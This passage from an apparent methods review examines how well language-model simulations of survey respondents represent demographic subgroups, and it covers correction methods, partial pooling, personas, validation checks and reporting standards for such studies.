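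Researchers can also train the model on human answers, but they can't then use the same answers to measure its error, because a model looks more accurate on answers it has already seen. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller sample, 74 of the 1,466 respondents to a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation, and tried to reproduce the answers of the rest. Respondents had rated the accuracy of 18 false and 18 true claims on a four-point scale. The table shows the average ratings before and after prediction-powered correction.

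| Prompting method | False claims, before | False claims, after | True claims, before | True claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions at once | 1.77 | 2.12 | 3.45 | 3.08 |
| One question at a time | 2.01 | 2.12 | 2.98 | 3.08 |
| All at once, with five people's answers as examples | 2.06 | 2.11 | 3.28 | 3.09 |
| One at a time, with the same kind of examples | 2.02 | 2.11 | 3.13 | 3.07 |
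| Real respondents | 2.04 | 2.04 | 3.13 | 3.13 |

The correction helped the worst simulation most and made some good ones slightly worse. After correction, all four methods produced nearly the same results, which suggests that the data from the 74 people largely determined them.

Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the 74 people. The version that chose among fixed answer categories did best on most measures. It got the direction right for 11 of 12 links between people's traits and their ability to tell true claims from false ones, though it exaggerated the links by 28 per cent. A version trained on the same people to write answers as text got the direction right for only six. Accuracy also varied between demographic subgroups, so the good overall result may not hold for each group. The researchers didn't compare the simulations with an ordinary regression fitted to the same people,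 which would have shown whether the language model was needed.

Without human answers to the new question, a researcher has to assume that the simulation's errors on it resemble those on earlier questions. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses those earlier errors to set the width of confidence intervals. When the researchers skipped this adjustment and treated GPT-3.5's answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies as real data, intervals that should have contained the true value 85 per cent of the time did so 3 per cent of the time.

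### Borrowing from other people instead of a model

Statisticians had a remedy for small groups before language models existed. Partial pooling moves a group's estimate towards what the rest of the data suggest, and it moves the estimate further when the group has fewer members. One simple version is

estimate for group j = (y_j + κ · p_j) / (n_j + κ)

Here n_j is the number of people in the group, y_j is the number who said yes, p_j is a prior guess at the share who would say yes, and κ is the number of people the guess counts as. With p_j at 50 per cent and κ at 10, the estimate for a group in which four of five people said yes is 9/15, or 60 per cent, instead of 80 per cent.

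If a simulated percentage is used as p_j, the sample doesn't correct it when nobody from the group is included. In that case, n_j and y_j are both zero and the estimate is exactly p_j, however many people from other groups have answered.

Kim tested this on a Korean media survey of 8,675 people, divided by sex and age into 14 groups. The main competing method was multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), a form of partial pooling that estimates how answers vary with age and sex. With a sample of 100 people, MRP estimated the groups' answers about as accurately as raw group averages did with a sample of 384. The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, for groups that Kim removed entirely from the sample.

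| Method | 50 people in the sample | 800 people in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated share as a fixed guess | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| MRP, no simulation | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| MRP with Gemini's simulated shares as a predictor | 8.3 | 3.7 |

In the last row, the model estimates from the observed groups how closely simulated and real shares are related, then applies that relationship to the missing group. Kim added this method after the planned comparisons, in which the simulated panels showed no reliable advantage over MRP. The gain was less than one point when a different language model, EXAONE, produced the panel.

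Still, this is encouraging evidence that a simulation can help with a group nobody sampled. It may not carry over to race, because racial groups have no natural order, whereas the age groups on both sides of a missing one give some indication of its answers. Even MRP was overconfident. When no group was missing, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 82 to 86 per cent of the time.

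### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune the simulator itself. Suh and colleagues, in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), trained models on SubPOP, a collection of 3,229 questions with the answer distributions of 22 US subpopulations. Training on whole distributions teaches a model how opinions vary within a group as well as what the majority thinks. This fine-tuning reduced the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers by 32 to 46 per cent compared with the best alternatives.

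The method needs published results for each group but no individual records. The reported gain is an overall figure, so the smallest groups may not have improved as much as the largest. A group with few respondents also has a noisy distribution for the model to learn from.

The gain may not transfer to every question either. In the last row of the table from Krsteski and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on SubPOP missed the true mean by 45 and 33 per cent on the two opinion questions before correction. It missed by 181 per cent on calories, which is unsurprising for a model trained on opinions.

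### Personas built from survey answers

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* uses real people's answers to write better personas rather than to train the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each respondent's answers to part of the US General Social Survey into a short profile. Thirty profiles per demographic group were then used to predict the group's answers to the remaining questions.

When the profiles used 80 per cent of the questions and each person's real demographics, they matched human answers more closely than a one-trait prompt such as "You are male". The total variation distance from human answers was 15, 5 and 9 per cent lower in the three random splits of the questions. The profiles began to outperform the simple prompt once they contained about 40 per cent of the questions, so a researcher needs a substantial survey to benefit from this method.

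Small groups benefited most, which is rare among these corrections. However, each group had only one defining trait, such as being over 65 or being Black, so the result doesn't show whether the correction helps groups that combine traits, such as older Black women.

Profiles from unrelated data (film reviews, shopping histories and other surveys) rarely beat the one-trait prompt. This was partly because the model often guessed people's demographics wrongly and put their profiles in the wrong group. Using the real demographics to assign profiles usually improved the match, and for some target surveys the profiles then beat the one-trait prompt.

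### Mixtures of personas

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, need only a set of anonymous responses from the target population. Their method draws a persona, then draws one real response as an example, and gives both to the model. The probability of an output y for a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ_k π_k · Σ_j Ω_kj · p(y | persona k, example j, x)

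The weights π_k and Ω_kj determine how often each persona and example appear. A small network learns the weights that make the real responses most probable, while the language model stays unchanged. Different examples change the outputs in different ways, which adds variety that a fixed persona lacks.

The method improved on the strongest competing method by 58 per cent on one measure of similarity to human text and by 28 per cent on another, in tests on news articles and reviews of films and restaurants. Those tests didn't cover survey answers or demographic groups. Small groups may not gain much, because weights that fit the whole dataset mostly have to fit the majority.

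### Stable differences within parties

Bang and colleagues propose personas that need no individual answers at all, which they call latent-predisposition personas. The method has four steps:

1. Each persona gets the usual demographics and party, plus random levels of political engagement, random importance ratings for six values, and random departures from its party's line on particular issues. Less engaged personas depart more often.
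2. The model gives a probability for each answer.
3. A formula like a low temperature sharpens these probabilities, so that a persona answers consistently when asked again.
4. A final adjustment makes the totals match published results, either for everyone or within each party.

The random traits keep the personas distinct despite the sharpening. With a Qwen model on one survey, the error in the correlations between opinions was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative at the same test–retest reliability. Two halves of the human sample differed by 1.10. The new personas also had the lowest error in the other five of the six combinations of two open models and three surveys. With GPT-6.1-Sol, whose answer probabilities the researchers couldn't access, the new personas did better when adjusted to national totals but worse when adjusted within parties.

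The final adjustment guarantees that totals match, so matching totals are not evidence of a good simulation. The main results also concern parties rather than races, and adjusting within parties does not ensure that Black and White Democrats differ realistically. A researcher interested in race would need published results by race and a new test.

### Cheap checks before the expensive one

Some failures are visible without a large human sample. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) asked nine models to answer as a man, as a woman and as an average person when rating how harmful various claims were to particular groups. The average for a population of men and women must lie between the men's average and the women's, but the average-person rating fell between the other two on at least 80 per cent of claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model,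 topic and prompt. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a little noise can push the average-person rating outside that range when the men's and women's ratings are almost equal.

They also used questions with predictable answers. They expected men and women to agree on obvious claims, such as "A circle is round", but to differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations, although some errors were tiny. GPT-4.1, for instance, produced a gap of 0.12 between men and women on a six-point scale for the obvious claims.

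Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made it meet both expectations but lowered its score on the consistency test from 44 to 19 per cent. Training on group averages can therefore improve the targeted comparison while making the answers less coherent as a population. These checks can rule out a simulation without the cost of a human survey, but they can't validate one.

### Testing every group the study reports

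A finished study should compare its simulated answers with human answers that were not used to build or correct the simulation. It should do this for every subgroup it reports, because a simulation can be accurate nationally and much less accurate for subgroups. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, simulated 1,500 US adults from their real traits for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. On approval of President Trump, the best model's average error was 4 percentage points overall and 8 points in subgroups. It estimated disapproval among Black adults at 85 per cent, when the real figure was 70.

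The errors were much larger on a less familiar question, about limiting local zoning rules to allow more housing. In the simulation, 59 per cent supported the idea, compared with 28 per cent of real people. Another 29 per cent of real people said they didn't know, but no simulated person did.

The full prompt, which Morris published in the report, suggests one cause. The model had to give the response that was "most likely given the question and persona". That is the mode, or most common answer, which will rarely be "don't know" even when many people are undecided. A different prompt might have worked better.

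The human test sample also needs enough people in each group. With 100 people in a group, the 95 per cent margin of error for a percentage near 50 is about 10 points, which would hide many of the errors described above. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires about 385 people per group.

### Simple baselines

The simulation should then have to outperform simple alternatives, and the hardest to beat is often the human sample that the researcher already has. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey and found that the average answer of two randomly chosen people was closer to the truth than the synthetic data in 60.8 per cent of cases. With 16 people, the human sample was clearly more reliable.

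For subgroup estimates, partial pooling of the same human answers is a fairer baseline than raw averages. For national totals, asking the model directly without personas is also a fair baseline. For individual records, the statistical populations that Kumagae and Kaneko used are suitable. A new persona prompt tested only against an older one can show a large improvement and still perform worse than all of these baselines.

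*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes the resulting decision as a choice to trust a panel, correct it or abandon it. As with the choice of persona format, researchers should decide what would count as failure before they see the results.

### What published papers leave out

Many papers don't give readers enough information to judge them. *Missing the Margins*, a review of 211 papers, found that many name no target population. It also compared the papers by their conclusions.

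| | Papers that found models representative | Papers that found them unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|
| No results by demographic group | 30% | 10% |
| Racial categories not listed | 47% | 9% |
| Racial categories beyond the largest US groups | 24% | 42% |

Favourable conclusions were more common among papers with less thorough analysis. This doesn't prove that closer analysis would have reversed them, partly because the reviewers also counted a paper as favourable if its own method for reducing bias worked. Eleven per cent of all the papers identified a model only as "ChatGPT", a name that covers many systems. The review stops at the end of 2024, so reporting may have improved since.

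A report on a simulated population should include at least:

- the target population, and the source and date of the benchmark data;
- the exact model version, the dates of the calls, the temperature and any other sampling settings;
- the full text of every prompt, including instructions that stay the same across personas;
- a list of attributes marked as supplied, filled in or left out, with the categories used and the distribution of each filled-in attribute;
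- the number of personas, distinct descriptions and calls per persona, and the number of answers discarded;
- the number of real people in each subgroup, with those used for tuning or correction listed separately from those used for testing;
- results for each subgroup beside those of a simple baseline.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* adds how accurately personas were assigned to groups, and Bang and colleagues add test–retest reliability. The list of attributes deserves particular care because only from it can a reader tell whether the population was drawn from census records or the model chose everyone's race.

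### Replacing participants or helping to plan a study

Some objections to replacing people with simulations apply even if the simulations are accurate. Taking part in a survey gives people a way to influence decisions about them. They can refuse a question, reject its premise or raise something the researcher hadn't considered. *Missing the Margins* cites work by Agnew and colleagues and by Kapania and colleagues in warning that technical fixes may not overcome the problems with simulating subgroups. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* similarly warns about using simulations instead of consulting underrepresented people. Krsteski and colleagues add that some respondents would lose income.

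The empirical case against replacing human participants with simulations is also strong for subgroups. The most reliable corrections need data from real members of each group, and those data provide most of the precision in the corrected estimates. If simulations no longer needed correcting, this argument would be weaker, but the objection about participation would still apply.

Limited uses of simulation are easier to defend because mistakes do less harm. Morris suggests using fake answers to find bugs in survey software. A researcher can also run a draft questionnaire through a model to look for confusing wording before testing it on people. Neumann and colleagues mention using simulations for pilot studies and for tasks that would expose people to disturbing material or reveal trade secrets.

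Simulation has also been suggested as a possible way to study hard-to-reach populations, but this use is harder to justify. Simulations are most attractive when researchers struggle to recruit people, but the same difficulty leaves few real answers for correcting or testing the results. Researchers can still use a simulation to find questions to ask, but they shouldn't treat its percentages as a measure of the group's views.
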